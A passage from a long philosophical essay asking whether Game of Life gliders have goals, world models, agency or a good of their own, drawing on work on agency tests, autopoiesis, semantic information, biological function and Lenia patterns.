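Including the creator in the system seems reasonable for a thermostat, since people buy one for the purpose its designers had in mind. For a glider, it means that two identical patterns in identical surroundings can be classified differently. A glider that formed by chance in a random grid has no creator who would have done otherwise. If an engineer aimed the glider, there is such a creator, but the goal seems to be the engineer's, just as the wish to be rid of mice belongs to the owner of a mousetrap. Including the creator therefore makes the whole system goal-directed but doesn't show that the glider is.

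It can also be hard to separate a glider from the process that created it. In the Alignment Research Center's set-up with two sensors, scientists who see only the readings explain the link between them by arguing that gliders form at random at the start and then travel from one sensor to the other. This explanation includes how the glider formed, so it doesn't apply if a gun fires a glider past both sensors. The scientists therefore end up detecting unusual events instead of gliders. The center suggests looking for the latest common cause of both readings, which would be the passing glider and not its origin, but isn't sure this will work.

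A lone glider's failure of the test is also weaker evidence than it seems. The sailor adrift without oars would fail for a similar reason, since she can't change course when she learns where the shore is. An agent indifferent to everything would fail too, because no change in the world would make another policy better for it. The test therefore can't distinguish an indifferent glider from one with no preferences.

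Kenton and colleagues' test doesn't settle Block's question either. A long enough list could include conversations in which someone tells the machine that its answers now have different consequences, along with sensible replies. The machine would then seem to adapt while still only looking up replies. The test detects causal relations by changing the world and watching what the system does, without examining how the system's parts produce the result.

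### What a glider can store

A glider is small enough that we can list all the information it could store. In empty space, a glider with a given heading is always in one of four phases, which can store at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The phases follow a fixed order, so the current phase can record only where the glider was in its cycle at an earlier time. Counting the four headings as well gives sixteen states, or 4 bits. Some disturbances change the glider's heading or make it skip a phase, so these bits can hold some information about what it last ran into.

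This doesn't include the glider's position, although people who build computers in Life use positions and arrival times to carry information. A glider's position can affect what happens to a pattern in its path, but it doesn't change how the glider itself behaves, because the rule is the same everywhere.

A system that can store very little information might still have a goal. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as wanting something, though it may need only one bit to switch a heater on and off. But to *represent* a goal, a system needs a part that stands for the target, could have stood for a different one, and guides what the rest of the system does. Specifying one cell in a 100-by-100 area as the target takes about 13 bits, which is more than a glider can store.

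A stored goal should be something we can change without changing the machinery that pursues it. In Flint's robot, a few memory cells specify where to push the ball, and the motors work the same way whatever those cells specify. A glider can't be divided this way, because the arrangement of its five live cells is both its heading and its machinery. In the phase worked through earlier, deleting any one of those cells stopped the glider for good. Someone could still say that the glider's heading stores, in 2 bits, the goal of going south-east, but they would then have to count the direction in which a thrown ball is moving as a stored goal too.

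The limit applies only to a single glider. A stream of gliders can store as much information as we like in the pattern of gaps between them, and a computer built in Life can store a target the same way Flint's robot does.

### General agents and world models

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that a system able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model approximates the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to another given state.

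Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions that depend on the goal and on everything that has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. In one of their examples, a robot has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and alert them. The agent's failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, it achieves each goal at least 80% as often as the best agent would. For any n greater than 1, it is then possible to calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

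```
|P̂ − P|  ≤  sqrt( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )
```

If P is 1/2 and the agent performs optimally on goals with up to 51 subgoals, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one, the same guarantee requires goals with up to 501 subgoals.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. Roughly, we ask it to repeat an action many times and let it choose whether to aim for a certain result at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. We can estimate how often the action has that result from the value of k at which the agent's choice switches. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the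 average error still shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities don't change over time, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions and shows that somewhat less general agents must also contain a model.

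The contrapositive is that if we can't recover an accurate model from a system's policy, the system isn't competent at a wide range of multi-step goals, as long as the other assumptions hold. It might still have a single goal, pursue many goals badly, or care only about what happens next. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next step even though its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities.

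We don't need the theorem to see that a glider isn't competent at a wide range of goals, and strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply. Life's grid is unbounded, and not every state is reachable from every other, since an empty grid stays empty. More importantly, a glider has no input specifying which goal to pursue and no second action to choose. At most, the theorem constrains what a pattern in a suitable finite world must contain if it can carry out long sequences of instructions.

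Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made an older and more ambitious claim of this kind in 1970, when they argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby proved only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible has a deterministic policy. Such a policy could assign the same action to every state. If having a policy like that were enough to count as having a model, a glider would have a model just because it keeps moving.

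### A boundary that moves

Before asking what a system contains, we have to decide which part of the world is the system. The computer scientist Martin Biehl starts with this problem in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018). He wants to define agents inside systems such as cellular automata, where the same law applies everywhere and seems to leave nothing for an agent to bring about. He takes agents to be entities that perceive, act and pursue goals, and he offers definitions of entities, perception and action, but not of pursuing goals.

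Biehl's entities are patterns in space and time, so a whole history of a glider could be one entity. Other methods pick out structures at each moment and then match them up from one moment to the next. This tends to fail when gliders collide, because the method can't tell which of the original gliders, if any, has survived. Treating the whole history as one pattern avoids the matching. Biehl's criterion is that every part of the pattern must make every other part more probable. For a given way of dividing the pattern into parts, he measures

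```
log2 [ P(whole pattern) / ( P(part 1) · P(part 2) · ... ) ]
```

and then takes the lowest value over all possible divisions.

For example, suppose a world has two cells that never change, each equally likely to start live or dead. The left cell is live both now and in the next generation with probability 1/2. The product of the separate probabilities is 1/4, so the measure is log₂((1/2)/(1/4)) = 1 bit. Both cells are live now with probability 1/4, which equals the product of their separate probabilities, so the measure is zero. The left cell continuing across both generations is therefore an entity, but the pair of cells isn't.

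A glider would probably qualify, since finding one at generation 4 makes it much more likely that there was a glider one cell further back at generation 0. But calculating the measure for anything as large as a Life grid requires significant approximations. Biehl also notes that soap bubbles meet the criterion, so qualifying as an entity is far from enough to make something an agent.

His definitions of action and perception compare what happens to an entity with what could have happened. Roughly, an entity acts if another entity could have been in the same surroundings and done something else, so that the surroundings alone don't determine what it does next. Two surroundings count as the same perception if they affect the entity's future in the same way. By this standard a glider seems to act, because two gliders with different headings can be in the same empty surroundings and go different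 ways. It also perceives a little, because it turns in some surroundings and not in others. This is a fairly undemanding sense of "act", and it doesn't require the glider to prefer one direction to another.

In an undated note, *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, Biehl explains why we can't simply split Life into two connected machines, a glider and its environment, that together reproduce the whole grid. This division would be permanent, but a glider can appear and disappear. Even while the glider exists, the split would require a function that takes any state of the grid and gives the state of the glider. After 17 generations, a glider is four cells further along its diagonal and one phase later in its cycle. Biehl describes a grid that contains a glider and a second one exactly where the first will be in 17 generations. A function that tracks the first glider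 would have to give two answers for this grid, one for each position.

We could avoid this by recording the whole history, which would show which glider came from which. But many definitions of agents assume a fixed division between agent and environment. Richens and colleagues need to know from the start what counts as the agent's actions and what as the environment's state. Biehl mentions methods for changing how systems connect as they run, but says more research is needed to cover systems that appear, disappear, grow or replicate.

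### Reading beliefs into a system's states

Suppose we draw a boundary anyway and let it move with the glider. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives conditions under which we can treat a system's internal states as beliefs. It uses an interpretation map, which assigns each internal state a probability distribution over some hidden feature of the world. The map is consistent if, whenever an input changes the internal state, the new state's distribution is the one Bayes' theorem requires.

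One of their examples is a machine that receives a series of heads and tails and stores only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose we interpret the machine as trying to work out whether a coin lands heads 2/3 of the time or 1/3 of the time, starting from even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the correct odds are always 2^d to 1. The machine's state therefore always matches the correct belief.

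But we could equally interpret it as choosing between 3/4 and 1/4, with odds of 3^d to 1. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the machine favours either. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor say that a system's dynamics alone can't determine the correct interpretation, though its designer's intentions might. They also point out that every machine, whatever its properties, has a trivial interpretation in which there is nothing to be uncertain about. A related paper, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), describes the aim of this work as finding what properties a physical system must have before we can claim it has a Bayesian prior.

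A glider in empty space has a slightly better interpretation. We can interpret each of its four phases as certainty that a hidden clock shows a particular number. The clock cycles through 1, 2, 3 and 4, advancing by one each generation. As long as the surrounding cells stay dead, the belief changes correctly. Live cells next to the glider would be an input that is impossible under the model, so the definition doesn't constrain how the belief should respond to them. But we could match the phases to the clock starting from a different number and be just as consistent, so we can't say which belief about the time the glider has, if it has one.

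Some of the same researchers later added goals in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). An observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of the agent and its environment as the agent's goal. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset, called a regulating set, that the system never leaves once it is inside. Each internal state of the agent corresponds to the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the regulating set. The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when we can interpret it in this way as having consistent beliefs according to which it is achieving its goal.

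A glider easily meets the theorem's conditions. Let the good set contain every situation in which the glider still exists, and let the regulating set consist of the glider's four phases in an otherwise empty grid. A glider in an empty grid keeps going forever, so it never leaves the regulating set. By the theorem, we can then say that the glider wants to exist and believes that the rest of the grid is empty. This belief is false if there is an eater ahead, but until they meet, the glider has the same cells and the same belief as it would if the eater were not there.

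Virgo and colleagues discuss a doorstop for the same reason. It has only one internal state, so the belief we attribute to it never changes, and they say we needn't take such an interpretation seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each new clue and whose next step depends on those beliefs. The glider has four phases, but in this interpretation all four correspond to the same belief, so it is much closer to the doorstop. That is a good reason not to credit the glider with a world model. However, Virgo and colleagues don't give an exact measure of how trivial an interpretation is, and they say much more remains to be worked out.

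### Does a structural test still need an observer?

Virgo and colleagues say that an observer has to choose which system to treat as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general claim. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a frame of reference. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal, and argue that each part of this depends on a choice:

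| Part of the definition | Abel and colleagues' example | The same choice for a glider |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A person's stick can count as part of the person | Five live cells, or 22 cells with the dead border |
| Source of action | The answer depends on which causal variables we use | Individual cells, or the course of the whole pattern |
| Goal | A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have 20 degrees as its goal | Going south-east, surviving or nothing |
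| Adaptation | Any change in output could count, or only a change in the policy | Turning when disturbed, or never changing its response to the same disturbance |

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and say they have neither an exact definition of a frame nor a formal proof. They also describe the choices as arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they suggest that we might choose a frame by how well it helps us predict or explain. Some choices are clearly worse than others by that standard, such as giving a rock the goal of "convincing all observers that it is a rock", which explains nothing about the rock.

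Kenton and colleagues accept a version of the claim. In their framework, whether a variable is a decision depends on which other variables are in the model. If the model leaves out a real decision but includes its effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. Suppose a researcher studying the glider that an engineer placed doesn't know about her, and includes only the glider's starting diagonal, the position of the eater and whether the glider arrives. Whenever an eater appears on one diagonal, the next glider starts on another. The procedure would label the starting diagonal a decision, and the researcher might think the glider had made it. Adding the engineer to the model would correct this.

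So structural tests still require interpretation, but they make it easier to see where. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but it has a definite value once we choose a frame, and some facts hold in every frame. Similarly, once we decide that the system is a lone glider and that its course is the supposed decision, whether the course adapts to an eater is a matter of fact. By contrast, two people who agree on everything a glider does can still attribute opposite utility functions to it.

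It may also be possible to prove something about a whole class of frames. A lone glider doesn't adapt to an eater ahead of it, whether we count the glider as 5 cells or 22, and whether we describe its course by heading or position. In the examples above, a glider seems to adapt only when something outside it, such as an engineer, adjusts its course. But a proof would have to specify which frames it covers, and Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose frames.

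Virgo and colleagues suggest two ways to depend less on an observer's choices. One is to study every possible boundary, goal and way of achieving the goal, or to score them as better or worse. The other is to look for biological reasons to treat some choices as more fundamental. For example, the good set could contain exactly those states in which the system still exists. This would give every system the same kind of goal and count against the eater. The observer would still have to decide when a glider has stopped existing, which is difficult for a pattern that replaces all its live cells every four generations.

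## Self-maintenance, function and a good of one's own

If an observer has to pick a goal for a glider, survival is a reasonable choice. Some biologists and philosophers think that living things have this goal whether or not an observer assigns it to them. A bacterium constantly makes its own parts and dies if it stops. They argue that some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad, even if nobody is watching and it feels nothing. The bacterium would then have values in the sense of having a good of its own. If the same argument works for gliders, this is the sense in which they come closest to having values.

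### A pattern that makes itself

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called the distinctive feature of living things autopoiesis, or self-production. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes produces components whose interactions keep the network going. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions make enzymes, which drive the reactions, and a membrane, which keeps the chemicals together.

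Maturana and Varela distinguished a system's organization, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the particular parts it has at the moment. A cell can replace all its molecules and still be the same cell, but it dies if it loses its organization.

Beer ran his exhaustive tests because he thinks gliders may fit this definition. The components are the states of the cells, and the processes are applications of the rule of Life. Over four generations, these processes reproduce the same arrangement. The dead cells around the live ones serve as a boundary. On this view, the glider at generation 4 is the same individual as the glider at generation 0, even though it occupies a different set of cells, because its organization has lasted.

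Beer calls this a sketch and says that the glider's organization still has to be defined formally and proven to fit. The boundary is probably the weakest part of the argument, because a biological cell makes the molecules of its membrane, whereas the dead cells that bound a glider already fill an empty grid. The argument also applies to much more than gliders. In a block, each live cell has three live neighbours that keep it alive, so a block seems to produce itself too. *Resilient Life* (2020) describes an experiment on many Life patterns that it classes as autopoietic, few of which coped well with disturbances.

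Maturana and Varela use "cognition" very broadly. A system's cognitive domain is all the interactions it can go through without ceasing to exist, so even a plant has one. Beer's tables give the part of the glider's domain that involves the cells next to it. He admits that "domain of interactions" would be a more neutral term, and he doesn't infer that gliders think.

Beer says that a glider divides its surroundings into "good" and "bad" ones, and that this brings "a subjective or phenomenal aspect" into the model. His results support a weaker claim. The category of surroundings that turn a wedge around wouldn't exist without wedges, just as the category of temperatures that melt snowflakes wouldn't exist without snowflakes. Beer also points out that a glider can't determine which way it is facing. From its own point of view, if it had one, it would have only two states, wedge and rocket,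 so it is hard to see how it could want to go south-east.

For Maturana and Varela, two systems communicate when each disturbs the other and both survive. Beer found that when two gliders meet on an otherwise empty grid, either at least one is destroyed or both continue unaffected. By adding live cells nearby, he could get two gliders to turn and then travel side by side, but they didn't affect each other after the turn.

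Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on theories of life and mind, objects that autopoiesis only distinguishes survival from destruction. An animal can be doing badly without being dead, and Di Paolo thinks this requires adaptivity, the ability to regulate itself in relation to the limits of its own survival. Beer replies that a glider's state affects what it can survive next. A glider in its wedge form survives about three times as many surroundings as one in its rocket form, so one could say that it is better off. But an undisturbed glider alternates between the two forms in a fixed cycle, regardless of what lies ahead, so it does not regulate how fragile it is.

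### Three conditions for agency

Di Paolo developed this idea with Barandiaran and Rohde in *Defining Agency* (2009), which sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings (individuality), be an active source of its interactions with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate this activity according to norms of its own (normativity).

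For individuality, they require a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, so that any of them would die out in isolation. A glider seems to meet this requirement. A live cell on its own dies in the next generation, but live cells in a glider keep some of their neighbours alive and bring dead ones to life. A block also meets the requirement.

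However, Barandiaran and his colleagues also require the system to be open. Their main example is a living cell, which has to keep taking in matter and energy. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still bases agency on systems far from equilibrium. The Game of Life has no energy, and a glider on an empty grid needs no supplies, so it is unclear what being far from equilibrium would mean for a glider. But Barandiaran and his colleagues say that autonomy doesn't have to be chemical, and suggest that even a network of social habits might have it, so lacking a metabolism doesn't rule out autonomy for a glider.

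Interactional asymmetry is a harder requirement for a glider to meet. An agent must sometimes alter the conditions of its interaction with the world, and it must do so in a way that helps to maintain itself. Someone who falls off a cliff and someone who dives off it move in much the same way once they are in the air, but the diver's muscles changed the diver's relation to the cliff just before the fall. An agent doesn't have to supply all the energy for what it does. A bird, for example, can use small wing movements to control how the wind carries it.

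A glider that hits live cells may reverse direction and happen to escape something that would have destroyed it, but this does not show regulation, since a ball that bounces off a wall also moves away from it. Barandiaran and colleagues say that regulation requires some gap between a disturbance and its full effect, during which the system can compensate. A glider has no such gap, because a single application of the rule both delivers the disturbance and determines the result.

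The third condition is that a system can fail by its own standard. Barandiaran and colleagues say that planets can't fail to follow the laws of nature. A glider can't fail to follow the rule of Life either, even when an eater destroys it. If it fails at anything, it fails to go on existing. On their account, ceasing to exist is a real failure for a self-maintaining network, because the network has to keep working to exist.

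The first five rows of this table are their examples, and the last applies the same tests to a glider:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
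| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glider | Arguably | No | Survival, at most | No |

A kitten warmed by its mother isn't the agent in that interaction, because the mother does all the warming, but being warm is still good for the kitten. A glider can therefore fail the test for agency and still have a good of its own.

### Information that helps a system to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use survival to define when information means something to a physical system. In the ordinary technical sense, two things share information if knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the state of the other. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count such information as semantic, or meaningful, if the system needs it to keep existing.

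We can measure this by scrambling the connection between the system and its surroundings and checking whether the system does worse. If we moved birds that store food to random parts of the forest, they couldn't find their stores and more of them would die within a year. Rocks moved to different fields would last about as long as before. A hurricane depends on energy flowing from warm water, but moving it to another patch of warm ocean would make little difference over the next hour.

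The measure needs a division between system and environment, a time limit, and a starting probability distribution over their joint states. It also needs a viability function V, which says how well the system is continuing to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use the negative of the entropy of the system's final state, where entropy measures how uncertain that state is. They then calculate

```
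value of information = V(actual start) − V(scrambled start)
```

The scrambled start keeps the same probabilities for the system and for the environment but makes the two independent. The amount of semantic information is what remains after scrambling as much as possible without changing viability. In one of their models, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows where. The agent has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about the food's location, but only 1.37 bits are semantic, because it can reach food in the three nearest places immediately and so loses nothing by confusing them.

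On an empty grid a glider has no semantic information, because its surroundings never vary, so it can't share information with them. We can vary them by placing an eater either south-east or north-west of the glider's starting point, with equal probability. The eater destroys any glider heading towards it. Half the gliders head south-east and half north-west. For simplicity, we treat the system's final state as the glider's heading, or "gone" if it was destroyed.

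| Starting arrangement | Survival before scrambling | Survival after scrambling | Value using survival rate | Value using negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every glider heads away from its eater | 100% | 50% | +0.5 | +0.5 bits |
| Every glider heads into its eater | 0% | 50% | −0.5 | +1.5 bits |
| Headings are independent of eaters | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |

The last column is a problem because when every glider is destroyed, the final state is certain, so its entropy is zero and its viability is as high as possible. By this measure, information that leads gliders to their destruction is worth three times as much as information that saves them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own model avoids this result by making death a high-entropy state, which is reasonable for a body that decays into many possible arrangements of molecules, but an eater leaves nothing of the glider behind.

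Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, and they offer the probability of being in a set of viable states as an alternative. We can easily list the sixteen states of a glider, whereas nobody knows exactly which arrangements of molecules make up a living bacterium. If we measure viability by the survival rate, the gliders in the first row have one bit of useful semantic information. Those in the second have one bit of harmful information, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert would call misrepresentation.

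A glider can have semantic information, but only because of how someone arranged the grid. The glider did nothing to acquire it and has the same cells in all three rows. To make the choice of starting distribution less subjective, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest picking the one that maximizes the value of information. This would make the glider appear to have more semantic information. If we put eaters on three of the four diagonals and always sent the glider along the free one, it would have two bits, and scrambling would reduce its survival rate to 25%.

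They also define *observed* semantic information, which a system picks up over time, as a bacterium does when it senses food. This is closer to what people mean by knowing something. Calculating it involves making the system respond at every step to typical surroundings instead of its actual ones. In Life this produces combinations of glider and surroundings that the rule doesn't allow, so someone would have to stipulate what happens next. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review of later work, describes a model in which researchers add noise to a forager's senses, which can't be done with a glider because it has no separate senses.

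The measure can't establish that survival is good for a glider. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function, though they hope it may be possible to derive one from a system's dynamics. They defend choosing survival because nearly any goal requires continued existence. That is a good reason to expect things with goals to need to survive, but it doesn't show that a glider has any goals.

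### Functions with and without a history

A heart can malfunction, so there must be something it is supposed to do. Philosophers have tried to explain this without appealing to a designer, and some of their explanations might imply that a glider has a purpose too.

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. For example, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is their function. Wright's definition, read literally, might apply to gliders, since the glider at generation 4 is there because the glider at generation 0 produced it. But Christopher Boorse objected that the definition would also apply to a leak in a gas hose. The gas knocks out the person who would have repaired the hose, so the leak is still there because it releases gas, yet nobody thinks releasing gas is the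 leak's function.

Selected-effects theories avoid this by requiring a history of selection. In Ruth Millikan's 1984 version, a thing's purpose is what its ancestors did that explains why they kept being copied. In the standard example, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert repeat, a frog snaps at small black spots because such spots were usually flies when its ancestors snapped at them. A glider that forms by chance has no ancestors of this kind, so on this view it has no purpose.

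One could call each glider the parent of the one four generations later, but the copies don't vary unless something outside disturbs them, and no variant outcompetes another by producing more copies. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* models how the density of gliders in random grids changes as they form, persist and collide. Patterns that last longer will be more common later, but the same is true of pebbles on a beach.

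Some gliders might have the history of selection that these accounts require. In *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, Turney (2021) evolves starting patterns by making them compete in a two-player version of Life and selecting the winners. If some of them won because they fired gliders at their opponents, the gliders fired by their descendants could have the function of disrupting an opponent, while an identical glider from random debris would have no function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject selected-effects accounts of meaning partly because they want a theory that depends on what a system does now, whatever its origin.

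Organizational theories also define a part's function by what it does now. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed in 2009 that a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organization that in turn maintains the part. A heart, for example, helps to keep alive the body that sustains it. To exclude things like candle flames, they also require the system to have different parts that contribute in different ways. A glider's live and dead cells contribute differently, so this requirement may not exclude gliders. If it doesn't, each live cell has the function of helping to produce the next phase, and a glider that hits a stray live cell and breaks up has malfunctioned.

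### Persisting and trying to persist

One objection is that a thing can persist without trying to, as a rock does for millions of years. Someone who thinks that gliders have a good of their own can reply that a rock persists because nothing happens to it, whereas a glider has to be rebuilt all the time. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who says that purpose comes in where a thing's identity "is not assured by mere inertial persistence". An organism, for example, stops existing unless something is done to maintain it.

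Jonas's distinction gives two answers for a glider. Its live cells don't last, so its identity isn't that of a lump of matter. But the pattern as a whole persists much as a moving body does in empty space. It will continue forever unless something gets in its way, and it never has to find, repair or avoid anything. Nothing about an empty grid threatens a glider the way starvation constantly threatens a bacterium.

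A system that is trying to persist should also do something different when its usual behaviour is about to destroy it. Bacteria swim away from some poisons. A bacterium in a strange environment may swim towards something that kills it, but we can still tell its response to danger from its response to food. A glider goes through the same cycle whether it is heading into open space or towards an eater.

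This objection seems right about trying, but an oak may not try to do anything either, and drought still seems bad for it. A defender of gliders could therefore say only that destruction is bad for them, not that they try to survive. But then self-maintenance alone would have to show that destruction is bad for a glider. Some surroundings destroy gliders, but it doesn't follow that this is bad for them. We don't say that destruction is bad for a whirlpool, though a whirlpool also keeps replacing the water it consists of. Either whirlpools have a good of their own too, or self-production alone isn't enough for having one. The second seems more plausible, and Di Paolo's adaptivity is a natural candidate for what is missing.

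### Who has interests

Biocentrists hold that all living things matter morally, including those that can't have experiences such as pain. Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986) describes each organism as a centre of activity directed at its own survival and well-being. We can make sense of what is good for a tree without supposing that it feels anything, but not of what is good for a pile of sand. Taylor separates the claim that something has a good of its own from the moral claim that we should respect it. So even if collisions are bad for gliders, it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to prevent them.

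A biocentrist would probably exclude gliders because they aren't alive. McCrum and Kee (2024), in *Conway's Game of Life as an Analogue to a Habitable World*, argue for a notion of "livingness" that goes beyond biology. They find that the Game of Life is unusual among 100 similar rules in how unpredictable its patterns are and how ordered its grids become. But they test the rule as a whole, so their results don't show whether a glider is alive.

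Peter Singer, the best-known defender of the opposing view, argues that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road doesn't harm the stone, because nothing we do to it could affect its welfare. On this view, a glider without experiences has no interests that a collision could frustrate, however well it maintains itself.

Oesterheld defines a pattern's welfare as the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by how probable each is for that pattern, and adds up the welfare of every pattern at every time step. He doesn't require sentience or set any threshold, so gliders are included automatically. They would fail to affect decisions only if their utility functions were constant.

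This sum counts a glider many times over. A pattern can be any finite set of cells, so the glider's five live cells are one pattern, those five plus the cells bordering them (22 in all) are another, and the five plus a distant dead cell are a third. On a grid of 100 cells, 2^95 sets contain those five, or about 4 × 10^28. On an infinite grid there are infinitely many, and Oesterheld acknowledges that the sum may have no finite value or may depend on the order of its terms. He also points out that doubling a utility function leaves the preferences unchanged but doubles their weight in the sum, and sets this problem aside.

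Oesterheld credits Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of reducing suffering, with seeing that if goal-directed behaviour is nearly universal, morally relevant preferences may be too. Tomasik has argued that video game characters differ from animals only in degree, so people who care a lot about animals might care a tiny bit about the more elaborate characters. A glider is far simpler than most of these characters, so it would presumably matter even less.

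Very small weights can add up, though. The Alignment Research Center estimates that a random grid of a trillion cells starts with about 40 million gliders. Someone who gives each glider a very small weight has to decide whether the total matters and what would count as helping them. Clearing the grid of debris would save the existing gliders from some collisions, but it would also prevent new gliders from forming.

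### Whether a proof needs a theory of experience

The participant who asked for a proof in 2022 said it would include a theory of internal experience. Whether this is right depends on how values relate to experience.

If anything that has experiences also has values, a proof that gliders have no values would imply that they have no experiences. Singer thinks that any being that can suffer has at least an interest in not suffering, so a proof that gliders have no values in this sense would have to show that they cannot suffer. It is hard to see how to do that without some theory of what suffering requires, but the theory wouldn't have to be complete. It would be enough to know one thing that all experience requires and gliders lack, such as a memory of more than a few bits.

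If experience is necessary for values but not sufficient, the participant's claim doesn't follow. One could prove that gliders lack some other necessary condition, such as having more than one option, without mentioning experience. The claim also doesn't follow if values are preferences or a biological good, because a thing with values might then lack experiences, and the reverse.

A theory of experience might not give the expected answer either. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a quantity called Φ, which measures how much more a system is than the sum of its parts. Many researchers reject the theory, but it does assign a Φ to cellular automata. McCrum and Kee calculated Φ for Life on a two-by-two grid whose opposite edges join up, and found it was lower than for most of the other rules. They don't interpret this as a measure of consciousness. Some arrangements also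 had a different Φ from their mirror images, which suggests a problem with the calculation.

A two-by-two grid is also too small to hold a glider. Their program's running time grows as n × 53^n for n cells, so a three-by-three grid would take nearly a billion times as long and still leave no room for the glider's border. If someone managed the calculation for a glider and found Φ above zero, a supporter of the theory would have to conclude that the glider has a small amount of experience.

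## Artificial life that senses and adapts

A glider never recovers its course after a disturbance, reacts the same way regardless of the consequences, and can store only a few bits of memory. But cellular automata can contain much more complex patterns than this five-cell one. Some of them pass tests that the glider fails, though they don't all pass the same tests.

### Lenia patterns that survive collisions

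Lenia is a family of cellular automata that generalizes Life. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 1 instead of being live or dead. At each step, the rule converts weighted sums of the values around each cell into an increase or decrease in that cell's value. Different weights and conversion functions give different rules. People had already found moving patterns in Lenia, mostly by hand, but these often died when they hit something.

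Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, automated the search. Their rules have 132 parameters, and the search also adjusts a starting square of 40 by 40 cells. The obstacles are disks in a separate layer of the grid, and they wipe out any part of a pattern that enters them. A pattern can't detect an obstacle from a distance, only by touching it and losing its shape. The search goes like this:

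1. Try 40 random settings and record where each pattern ends up.
2. Pick a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern has reached.
3. Take the recorded setting that came closest to the target, often with some random changes.
4. Run it for 50 steps with eight obstacles in random places, compare the result with a disk drawn at the target, and adjust the setting to reduce the difference. Repeat this many times.
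5. Record where the new pattern ends up and go back to step 2, for 120 rounds in total.

Step 4 adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each one would affect the error and then changes them all in the direction that reduces it. This works in Lenia because its values are continuous, whereas each cell in Life is either alive or dead.

Ten searches produced 1,600 settings, and 486 of them gave a moving pattern that held together. Hamon and colleagues then ran these patterns for 2,000 steps, forty times as long as in the search, in 50 layouts of 24 obstacles. Of the 486 patterns, 261 survived in more than 95% of the layouts. When they tried 117,000 random settings, they found only 30 moving patterns, 20 of which passed the same threshold. So the search was far better at finding moving patterns, but the patterns it found were no more likely to survive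 stationary obstacles than the random ones.

The advantage of the search shows up in harder tests. This table gives average survival rates for the ten best patterns from each source, where "best" means the fastest among obstacles of those that passed the 95% test:

| Disturbance | Found by the search | Found at random | Found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 stationary obstacles | 100% | 100% | 98% |
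| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 97% | 42% | 2% |
| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 71% | 13% | 0% |
| Random noise in every cell update | 32% | 44% | 70% |

The search never used moving obstacles, so the second and third rows show that its patterns can cope with something new. In the last row, the order of the three groups is reversed. How robust a pattern looks depends on what we do to it, as with the block in Life, which repairs a missing cell but little else. We also can't compare these percentages with Beer's figures for the glider, because Beer tried every possible arrangement of neighbouring cells, while Hamon and colleagues tried disks of their own choosing.

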